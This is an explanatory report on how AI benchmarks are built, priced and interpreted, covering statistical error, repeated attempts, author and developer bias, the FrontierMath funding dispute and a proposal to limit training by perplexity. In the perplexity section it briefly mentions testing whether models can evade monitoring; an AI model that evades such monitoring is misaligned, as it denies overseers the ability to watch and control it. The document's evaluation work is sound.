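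GDPval instead reports how often experts prefer a model's work to a professional's, or rate it as equally good. This measure can be used for office work that no program can grade, and it doesn't require estimating how difficult the tasks are. The experts compare only finished products, but readers may take a result near 50% to mean that the model can do half the job or replace the average worker. The score also has a ceiling, because a model that wins every comparison gets 100% whether its work is slightly better or far better.

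A score can be stated in dollars, which seems the most useful unit for a manager. The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index cost roughly $151,000 in total. A model whose work clients would accept on 15.8% of them has done about $24,000 worth of work, if those projects had average prices. That figure is based on what clients paid people, so it doesn't show how much the model could earn or save. If a model can do a certain kind of animation for a few dollars, competition will push the price down, and somebody still has to find out which 15.8% of the projects were acceptable. A dollar total also gives a $5,000 project as much weight as fifty $100 ones, so a few expensive projects can decide the result.

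Epoch's general capability index estimates models' abilities from their results on many benchmarks, using statistical methods related to METR's, but its scale isn't tied to human time or anything else outside the tests. The index can therefore combine tests that have nothing in common, and it keeps working when one of them saturates. But its record score of 174 can only be interpreted by comparing it with other models' scores. Hong's results at Epoch show that the top model isn't necessarily good enough for a reader's purpose, though readers are likely to assume it is.

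Equal steps on an index also aren't necessarily equal gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark scores can usually put models in order but can't show how much better one is than another. A small rise in a score may bring a huge gain in usefulness, or almost none. An AI system that made a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts would be transformative, while one that paid the right supplier 90% of the time would be useless to an accounts department. The argument also applies to time horizons. Two hours is twice as long as one hour, but a model with a two-hour horizon isn't twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon, and Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that the same multiple can stand for very different amounts of progress.

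## What does a trustworthy score cost?

METR couldn't measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely because it had too few tasks that the model failed. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that one task more or less could have moved an estimate of the model's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. More long tasks would solve this, but somebody has to write each one, check it, time people on it, and pay for every new model to attempt it.

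### Writing, checking, timing and running

The best public figures on the cost of writing a benchmark task come from the market for training material, where AI developers buy automatically graded tasks that can also be used for testing. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this market for Epoch AI's newsletter. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. If the model has to operate an application, the builder also needs a working copy of the application. A copy costs about $20,000 for a simple website and perhaps $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack, though one replica can support hundreds of tasks. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Anyone buying tasks for a held-out test set needs exclusivity, because otherwise a developer could buy the same tasks for training.

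Most of the cost of checking tasks is labour. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates to select the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or about ten reviews per task kept. If a review took half an hour at $50 an hour (both figures are guesses), checking cost about $255 per task kept, and many of those tasks still turned out broken. Builders also need evidence that a task can be done. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts by a model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $3.26 for one attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task, so 64 attempts at one task would cost about $209.

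Timing people costs more as tasks get longer. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on such a task, since many would have to quit their jobs. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. That would cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate, but a realistic estimate is more than $1 million. This works out to more than $300 an hour, which is plausible if it includes scarce specialists, recruitment and failed attempts.

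Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), from the EvalEval Coalition, collects the costs of running models. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per attempt. Making eight attempts at each task instead of one would have cost about $320,000. On SWE-bench Verified, Ndzomga found average costs per task from $0.08 for DeepSeek R1 to $32 for Claude Opus 4.1. Spending more doesn't reliably raise the score. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and harness scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171.

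Research tasks cost more to run. In PaperBench, an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and testing one agent costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for an LLM judge. Short tasks have become cheaper. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running GPT-5.2 Codex on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at $225, or $0.45 per task. But benchmark builders keep moving to longer tasks, and Epoch AI allowed $300 per problem on FrontierMath Erdős.

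The table adds up an invented budget for 100 tasks that take a person eight hours each.

| Cost | Assumptions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $2,000 per task | $200,000 |
| Checking | Three reviewers, two hours each per task, at $50 an hour | $30,000 |
| Timing | Two people per task, at $50 an hour | $80,000 |
| Running | Ten models, eight attempts per task, at $3.26 an attempt | $26,000 |

Running the models is the smallest expense here, but it recurs with every new model. At $32 an attempt, it would cost $256,000, making it the largest expense.

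### How many tasks are enough?

This budget of $336,000 buys a fairly imprecise score. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model passes 50% of 100 tasks, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points, so its true pass rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Reducing it to 1 point would take 2,500 tasks, which would cost $5 million to write at $2,000 each.

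Related tasks count as fewer. A model that misunderstands one firm's accounts will probably fail several tasks based on them. If the tasks come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have a correlation of $r$, the effective number of tasks is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

If a benchmark has ten tasks from each of ten firms, and tasks from the same firm have a correlation of 0.3, its 100 tasks provide only about as much information as 27 independent ones. The standard error is then 9.6 points instead of 5. Taking one task from each of 100 firms would avoid this, but the builder would have to find 100 firms.

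Comparing two models takes fewer tasks, provided that both attempt the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for language models. If $b$ is the share of tasks that only model A passes and $c$ the share that only model B passes, the standard error of A's lead is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose model A passes 62% of 500 tasks and model B passes 58%. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.1 points for the difference, so A's 4-point lead could be chance. But if A alone passes 8% of the tasks, B alone passes 4%, and both get the same result on the other 88%, comparing them task by task gives a standard error of 1.5 points, and the lead is probably real. This comparison requires no extra testing, but it does require results for each task, and Hugging Face notes that evaluators usually publish a single accuracy figure.

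### What repeated attempts buy

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much luck affects a score, using 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. It tested three models in two harnesses, running each combination ten times. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Turning off the models' deliberate randomness didn't make the results repeatable. In one pair of attempts, the model's output was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then the wording differed slightly, the two attempts searched for the bug in different ways, and only one fixed it.

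Repeated attempts average out this kind of luck, but not the luck of which tasks the builder chose. Let $p_i$ be a model's chance of passing task $i$. With $r$ attempts at each of $n$ tasks, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{r}\right]$$

Only the second term shrinks as $r$ grows. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. These figures imply that the two terms are about equal when $r=1$, so the standard error is 2.1 points with one attempt per task, 1.6 with eight, and 1.5 with infinitely many.

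For a builder who has already paid for the tasks, running each one eight times instead of once is still far cheaper than adding new ones. The 3,500 extra attempts cost about $11,000 at $3.26 each. Getting the same precision from new tasks would take about 390 of them, or roughly $780,000 at $2,000 each. Attempts beyond the eighth, though, add almost no precision.

Repeats are worth more when the aim is to compare two systems on the same fixed tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

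$$R = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

full runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $\sigma$ at 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per system and a 1-point difference takes 36. At $225 a run, that is about $4,000 and $16,000 for the two systems together. Even then, the better system on these 500 tasks may not be better on others. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) goes to the extreme of 52 runs per pairing of agent and model on a single task, which is a good way to study variation but can't show how an agent would do on anything else.

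Repeated attempts are also the only way to measure reliability. A firm that can't check every result may want to know how often a model succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at a task. Raising the average pass rate to the power $k$ can give a figure that is far too low. For DeepSWE-preview and five attempts, it gives 0.344⁵, or about 0.5%, but the measured figure was 15.5%. For Devstral-2 in the other harness, it gives 10%, compared with a measured 49.1%.

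The shortcut fails because tasks differ in difficulty. The right quantity raises each task's own chance to the power $k$ before averaging, and that can never give a lower answer:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^k \;\geq\; \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\Big)^k$$

A model that always passes half the tasks and always fails the other half succeeds five times out of five on 50% of tasks, but the shortcut of raising its average pass rate to the fifth power gives 3%. The shortcut is right only if every task is equally hard for the model.

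Each $p_i$ is also uncertain. If a model passes a task in 8 of 10 attempts, the chance that five attempts picked at random from those ten all succeeded is $\binom{8}{5}/\binom{10}{5}$, or 22%. Bjarnason and colleagues use this method rather than calculating 0.8⁵, which is 33%, because raising a rough estimate to a high power overstates the result on average. Their method needs at least $k$ attempts per task, so measuring reliability always costs more than measuring average success.

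### When more tasks don't help

A builder who uses LLM judges also has to decide how many to pay for, because extra tasks can't average out one judge's preferences. Anand calculated how many questions MT-Bench would need with different numbers of judges. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 took 77 questions with one judge but 30 with two. Reaching 0.78 took 209 questions with one judge but 30 with three. With one judge, reliability could not exceed 0.798, however many questions were added.

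Improving the instructions may be cheaper than adding judges. When Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own scoring instructions and reference answers, the number of judges needed to reach the usual standard of 0.80 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. The number also depends on which judges a builder would consider. With the general rubric, it was 5 for a pool of current models, but 25 when the pool also included a weak judge and an outdated one. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand found were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably with one judge.

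*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of limit for harnesses. Here the limit comes from how well a model fits a particular harness, rather than from a judge's preference for a particular system. Across nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models regardless of harness. Even with infinitely many similar tasks, reliability for ranking models would rise by at most about 0.10, and on one web-browsing benchmark only from 0.148 to 0.153.

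Most of these benchmarks had results from only two harnesses, so the estimates are rough. Even so, a buyer who will use a product exactly as tested can rely on the ranking. Someone who wants to know which model is better in general should pay for tests in more harnesses before adding more tasks.

### Running fewer tasks

Ranking models takes far fewer questions than large question sets contain. Hugging Face reports that HELM, a large collection of language tests, gave nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computation. Another project used 100 carefully chosen questions to estimate scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,000 questions, with an error of about 2%. For agents, the best savings that preserve rankings are smaller, at 2 to 3.5 times.

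Sampling error explains much of this difference. With 14,000 independent questions, the standard error is at most 0.4 points, which is far more precise than most comparisons require. Many agent benchmarks have only about 50 tasks and a standard error of up to 7 points, which leaves little room to remove tasks. Each agent task also involves a long run whose outcome depends partly on chance, and changing the harness can alter which tasks a model passes.

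For agents, Ndzomga cuts the cost by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. The information in a single pass or fail is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the task's pass rate, so it is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.09 at 90%. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Even on harnesses that weren't used to choose the tasks, the best selection method ranked 90% of agent pairs correctly. The subsets were much worse at predicting actual scores, so a firm can use one to shortlist models but not to forecast how often they will succeed. As models improve, the middle tasks become easy, so someone still has to run the full set occasionally.

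Asgari and colleagues had some success estimating a benchmark's full score from a subset of its tasks. Their method groups tasks by features such as project and length, then takes tasks from each group in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it ran 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which cut the cost from $225 to $47 and gave an estimate 0.8 points off the full score. This is one favourable example, and a random sample of 100 tasks, with a standard error of about 4 points, would come at least that close by luck about one time in six. Across ten benchmarks, the method had the lowest typical error on five.

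Other methods save money during the test. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes stopping an agent partway through a task and predicting whether it would have succeeded. An adaptive test picks each task based on the results so far, but *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that the chosen tasks may no longer represent the full benchmark. For ranking models across many kinds of agent work, Hardy and colleagues recommend using a few tasks from each of several benchmarks. They estimate that a balanced selection would cut the cost of the nine-benchmark leaderboard from $47,000 to about $19,000 with similar reliability, or to $8,144 with a reliability of about 0.71.

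### Do harder tests have to cost more?

Once the best models pass nearly everything, somebody has to write harder tasks. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that this becomes steadily more expensive. In their model, a system's score is

$$s = q+\xi+\frac{\varepsilon}{B}$$

where $q$ is its true quality, $\xi$ is bias from causes such as leaked answers, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. They call $B$ the benchmark's validity, and it adds up what each task contributes:

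$$B=\sum_j \omega_j\,\phi(\theta_j-c)\,(1-z_j)$$

Task $j$ has weight $\omega_j$ and difficulty $\theta_j$, and $z_j$ is the extent to which developers have seen it or tuned their models to it. The ability of the best current models is $c$. The function $\phi$ peaks at zero, so a task is most informative when its difficulty matches the best models' ability. As $c$ rises, old tasks contribute less, $B$ falls, and noise affects the score more.

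Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a task rises faster and faster as the task gets harder, because few experts can write the hardest ones. They also assume that whoever pays for a benchmark receives only a fraction $\alpha$ of its value to society. A private producer therefore stops investing while more spending would still benefit everyone else.

The assumption about informative tasks is sound for comparing models, and Ndzomga's filter relies on the same idea. But $B$ is a poor measure of validity in the usual sense, because a set of obscure puzzles at the right difficulty would have a high $B$ even if nobody cared about the ability it measured. The best models are also not always the relevant ones, since a firm choosing between two cheap models needs tasks that separate those two.

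The evidence on cost is weaker. It comes from micro1, a firm that recruits and supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, and that benefits if customers believe experts are scarce. The data cover more than 1,000 professionals, who generally earned more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. Harder work therefore paid better, but comparing only these two groups can't show that costs rise at an increasing rate, and an hourly wage isn't the cost of a finished task. A founder whose company builds such tasks told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", and that the difficult part is managing them and controlling quality.

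Hard tasks don't always need brilliant authors, either. Choosing a larger program makes MirrorCode harder, and the original program supplies the right answers. The cost of timing people does rise, because it is proportional to the length of the task. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, timing people on tasks long enough to test those models will cost ten times as much each year as the year before, even at the same hourly pay.

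Underinvestment follows directly from assuming that $\alpha$ is less than one, and Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that nobody has measured $\alpha$. But the market for training tasks fits their account. A developer keeps the benefit of its own training tasks, while its competitors can use a public benchmark for free. According to Barber and Denain, Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, and an employee at one supplier estimated that requests for training material outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

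### Can budgets keep up?

On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski argued that benchmarks are getting more valuable as well as more expensive, because it matters more to know what a powerful system can do. Burnham suggested thinking of the benchmarking budget as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. The industry can afford more expensive benchmarks. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and a million dollars for timing people is about 0.005% of that. But most of the industry's money belongs to the developers whose models are being tested.

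How long a benchmark lasts matters as much as its price. GPQA cost roughly $100,000 and, by Burnham's account, took about two years to saturate, or around $4,000 per useful month. A million-dollar benchmark that lasted six months would cost about $167,000 a month. Burnham replied that even a benchmark that models saturate on release day is useful because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number, though it can't help a buyer choose between models.

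Burnham's more practical suggestion is to publish a small trial set before building the rest. If a model passes all of ten independent tasks, its true success rate is probably above 74%, because a weaker model would pass all ten less than 5% of the time. Ten tasks at $2,000 each cost $20,000, and they could save a builder from spending $1 million on 500 tasks that are already too easy. Ten tasks are far too few to rank models, but they can show that a project isn't worth continuing.

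AI also speeds up the work. Pressed for a number, Adamczewski guessed that it made building benchmarks twice as fast, but noted that people judge such gains badly. The gain is probably largest in programming. Burnham, who still reviews every problem personally, said that AI wasn't good at finding suitable problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems. METR's staff saw no use for the evaluations that models designed for them. AI also can't shorten the month that a person needs for a 160-hour task, although a builder can pay many people to work at once.

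Time may therefore be harder to find than money. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they roughly triple during a six-month project. Finishing in three months would cut the growth to a factor of about 1.8, which helps a lot but doesn't solve the problem. A builder who needs six months would need to choose tasks about three times as long as today's models can manage, or the benchmark will be too easy at release.

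## Does it matter who writes the benchmark?

AI developers can most easily pay for good benchmarks, but they also have models to sell. Every benchmark requires choices about tasks, tools and grading, and each choice suits some models better than others, so a developer can favour its own models without rigging the test outright.

### Choices that favour a model

Suppose model A passes 80% of mathematics tasks and 60% of programming tasks, while model B passes 70% of both. Two honest benchmarks can then rank them differently, because A scores higher if there are more mathematics tasks than programming tasks and B scores higher if there are fewer. Real models differ in this way, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did on Epoch AI's general index and on software engineering.

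The author also decides whether the model writes text or operates an application, and which harness it runs in. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench nearly doubled when it ran in Anthropic's own harness. When a developer makes its own harness the default, rivals' models run in software that nobody tuned for them, though the developer may have chosen it only because its staff know it best.

The direction of a rubric's bias is harder to predict. People who write grading criteria think of faults they have seen, and a developer's staff have mostly seen their own model's faults. This could make the rubric unusually hard on that model. But the rubric could also favor it, because the company may already have trained those faults away and the rubric may miss faults that only rival models have.

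Reference answers can favour a model if the author uses that model to write them. Say a model writes 100 questions and answers, and five of the answers are wrong. When the same model takes the test, it will probably repeat its five mistakes and score 100%, while a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%.

The timing of a benchmark's release can also favor its developer. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, or about 7 points a month. If a developer publishes a similar benchmark on the day it releases a new model, a rival's model that came out three months earlier could be about 20 points behind just because it is older.

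### Who writes benchmarks, and what they gain

| Author | Possible interest in the result | Typical access |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Sales, publicity, influence over regulation | Its own unreleased models, and often the test questions |
| Data vendor | Demand for the training data and evaluations it sells | Paid experts and private tasks, but mostly public models |
| Academic group | Publications and citations | Public models and a small budget |
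| Nonprofit evaluator | Donations, attention, continued access to models | Sometimes unreleased models, on terms the developer accepts |
| Government institute | Evidence for policy, and its own standing | Sometimes models with their safeguards off |

Developers and vendors often want opposite results. A developer wants its models to score well, whereas a vendor such as Mercor can sell more data and evaluation if models do badly at something. When their benchmarks agree about a model, the result is more believable than it would be from either benchmark alone.

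Nonprofit evaluators depend on donors. Epoch AI lists a $22.7 million grant for general support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in October 2026. This funding gives Epoch little reason to prefer one company's models to another's. It may still have a reason, as academics do, to prefer tests that produce striking results, because benchmarks without them get little attention.

### FrontierMath

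Epoch AI has also taken money from a developer. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 advanced mathematics problems at the core of the original FrontierMath. OpenAI owns the problems and has the statements and solutions for all but 50. For those 50, it was to receive only the statements. Epoch can test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. A competing developer could therefore get the same access only if OpenAI agreed.

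Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because their agreement required OpenAI's permission for public disclosure. Epoch got that permission shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3 in December. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the funding became public only when OpenAI announced its record score. Even then, Epoch didn't say that OpenAI could see the solutions.

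More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for FrontierMath. An online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contributors hadn't known about the funding. Its author believed most of them expected the questions and answers to stay completely private. The agreement never barred Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch conceded that it should have done so more systematically.

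Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose a company has ten equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the company releases the version that scores best, that score will be about 3 points too high on average. The post repeated a second-hand claim that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which can include this kind of selection. OpenAI denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3.

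Epoch's remedy was to withhold the solutions to the 50 problems, so that it could compare a model's results on them with its results on the other 250. If the two sets are equally hard and a model solves a quarter of the problems, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times \left(\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{50}\right)} \approx 6.7 \text{ points}$$

A gap of less than about 13 points could be chance. The 50 problems could show that a model had memorised the solutions, but not that a company had picked whichever of ten versions scored highest by chance. OpenAI can also see from the problem statements which topics come up.

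Epoch also promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they take part, and to publish that information. Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing a benchmark's questions lowers its validity, while publishing its procedures raises it. Epoch was right to keep the questions secret, but readers needed to know who could see them.

Even a developer with no contract may be able to see the questions, because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send them there. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmarks of proprietary models more trustworthy. A double-blind test like this would hide the tasks from the developer and the model's internals from the evaluator. It would solve the access problem much better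 than a verbal promise, but it wouldn't change who chose the tasks.

### Keeping the tasks that models fail

Builders often try candidate tasks on current models and keep those the models fail, since a task that every model passes can't be used to distinguish between the models. The result therefore depends on which models the builders tried.

Suppose three equally good models attempt 100 candidate tasks. All three fail the same ten, and each also fails ten that the other two pass, so each model passes 80% of the full set.

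| Tasks the builder keeps | Number | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Those that A fails | 20 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Those that A or B fails | 30 | 33% | 33% | 67% |

Filtering a benchmark with a model puts that model at a disadvantage, so an author who filters only with rivals' models gives its own model an advantage, possibly without realising it.

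Models don't answer the same way every time, which weakens the effect. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has a 34% chance of making at least one mistake in four attempts. If that mistake gets the question into the benchmark, the model will still answer it correctly 90% of the time in the actual evaluation.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used a filter like this for a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, and each family is built from a seed question. The builders kept a seed only if at least one of five models made a mistake in four attempts. They also required that a failure look absurd for such a capable model.

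The five models were two versions of Gemini, two of Claude, and GPT-5.5. Together they made 20 attempts at each seed, so a question that each of them gets right 99% of the time had an 18% chance of passing this filter. The filter was therefore fairly mild, but it was slightly uneven across companies. A question that only one company's models got wrong, 5% of the time, had a 34% chance of passing if that company was Google or Anthropic, which each had eight attempts, and a 19% chance if it was OpenAI, which had four. The exam may therefore contain more of the questions that Gemini and Claude tend to get wrong.

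Google is also holding a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If the builders add these tasks to the exam, the models that contestants tried most will score lower.

### When the author's own model loses

On Google's own exam, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, GPT-6.2 Sol second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Models were ranked by the share of question families they got right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on 136 families, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, so small gaps near the top could be luck. Similarly, a year earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led OpenAI's GDPval when the benchmark launched.

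These results rule out a bias large enough to guarantee the author first place, but not a smaller one. If a rival's model is really $D$ points better than the author's, and the author's choices add $d$ points to its own model's score, the published lead is $D-d$. The rival still ranks higher whenever $D$ is larger than $d$. Google's choices could have lifted Gemini 4 Neon from fifth to third, or the filter could have pushed it down from first, and we can't tell which from the published ranking alone.

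The scoring rule and the choice of domain strongly affected the results of this exam. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts, but between 80.5% and 92.4% under the strict rule. Questions about pictures accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. A text-only version with ordinary scoring would have made the models look much more dependable, and it might have ranked them differently.

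An author may also care about something other than the ranking. OpenAI benefits if businesses believe that AI can nearly match professionals, and GDPval's top score of almost 48% supported that belief even though an Anthropic model earned it. A developer can also decide not to publish a benchmark on which its models do badly. It is a good sign when a developer publishes a benchmark on which its own models lose, but people outside the company can't know how many others it withheld.

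### How large is the effect?

There is little direct evidence. A single benchmark can't separate an author's influence from the real strength of its model, so researchers would need at least two authors to write tasks to the same brief and would then test both authors' models on both sets. Let $s_{A,B}$ be the score of author A's model on author B's tasks. The average home advantage is

$$\frac{(s_{A,A}-s_{B,A})-(s_{A,B}-s_{B,B})}{2}$$

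Suppose A and B each build a model and write a benchmark. A's model leads B's by 70% to 60% on A's tasks and by 64% to 62% on B's. Averaging the 10-point and 2-point leads shows that A's model is about 6 points better, and that writing the test improved the writer's margin by 4 points on average.

The same experiment would work if a different language model wrote each set of questions. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain here. A wrong answer key favours the model that wrote it, and familiar wording might too. But if the builders keep only questions that the model that wrote them fails, the test will be biased against that model. A builder can avoid most of the problem by having people check the answers and by using questions from several unrelated models.

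Datacurve audited its own benchmark, DeepSWE, and found far less leniency than outsiders found in a later test. This is the closest thing to a measurement of author bias in software engineering. But the two audits addressed different questions about one company's product, so they are a reason to want outside checks but can't be used to estimate the usual bias.

### Should perplexity replace benchmarks?

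In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to disagree publicly about which quantity to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If a text has $N$ tokens, and the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

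Lower values are better. A value of 0.90 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41%, and 0.69 means about 50%. Developers also call it pretraining loss, because they measure it after the model's first stage of training, which uses large amounts of text. Measuring it doesn't require anyone to write questions or grade answers.

OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

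A limit reverses the usual incentive, because a developer that wants to keep training benefits if its model looks weak. The choice of tokens alone could decide who reaches the limit first. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-perplexity of 900. If one model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average is 0.90 per token. If the other splits it into 1,300, its average is 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove the difference, and OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment wouldn't be hard.

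Better prediction also doesn't always mean more right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the less accurate of two models can have the better perplexity. Suppose two models answer a series of questions with two options each. One always gives the right option a 60% probability, so it is never wrong, and its log-perplexity is 0.51. The other gives the right option 99% on four-fifths of the questions and 30% on the rest. It is wrong a fifth of the time, but its log-perplexity is 0.25, and lower is better.

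Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's main evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

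Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) summarises another objection, that developers could use the pause to find better ways to train models.

An outside estimate supports part of Kaplan's case. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of these models (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that closed models behave the same way, but if they do, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

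Both companies have an interest in the rule, but readers can accept Kaplan's main point without trusting Anthropic, because the losses are OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, independently noticed that they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Kaplan would instead combine a capability index for finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. This doesn't obviously favour Anthropic, since its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index in November and would have been among the first models to reach a limit based on it. Perplexity remains useful for tracking pretraining, but a low limit on it could still let through a model far more capable than the ones it stops.

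## Can developers' scores for their own models be trusted?

Most people first see a model's scores in its developer's launch announcement. Somebody else usually wrote the benchmarks, but the developer chose which version of the model to run, in which harness, on what budget and how many times, and which results to publish. Those choices can make a comparison misleading even when every number is accurate.

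### What the footnotes disclose

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra shows many of these choices because its footnotes are unusually detailed. OpenAI reports each score as the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Astra ran with an extra message asking for clean code that followed the project's conventions. OpenAI says it did not optimise this message for the test, and the footnote mentions no such message for rival models. The rivals' scores come from several sources. On a health benchmark, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. On OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark's builders produced Claude's scores. Three of the scores listed for Claude Fable, on two benchmarks, come from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

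Some of these choices favour Astra and some favour its rivals. OpenAI also published results in which Astra scored below a rival. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Even with the extra message, Astra scored slightly below Claude Fable 5 on both parts of FrontierCode.

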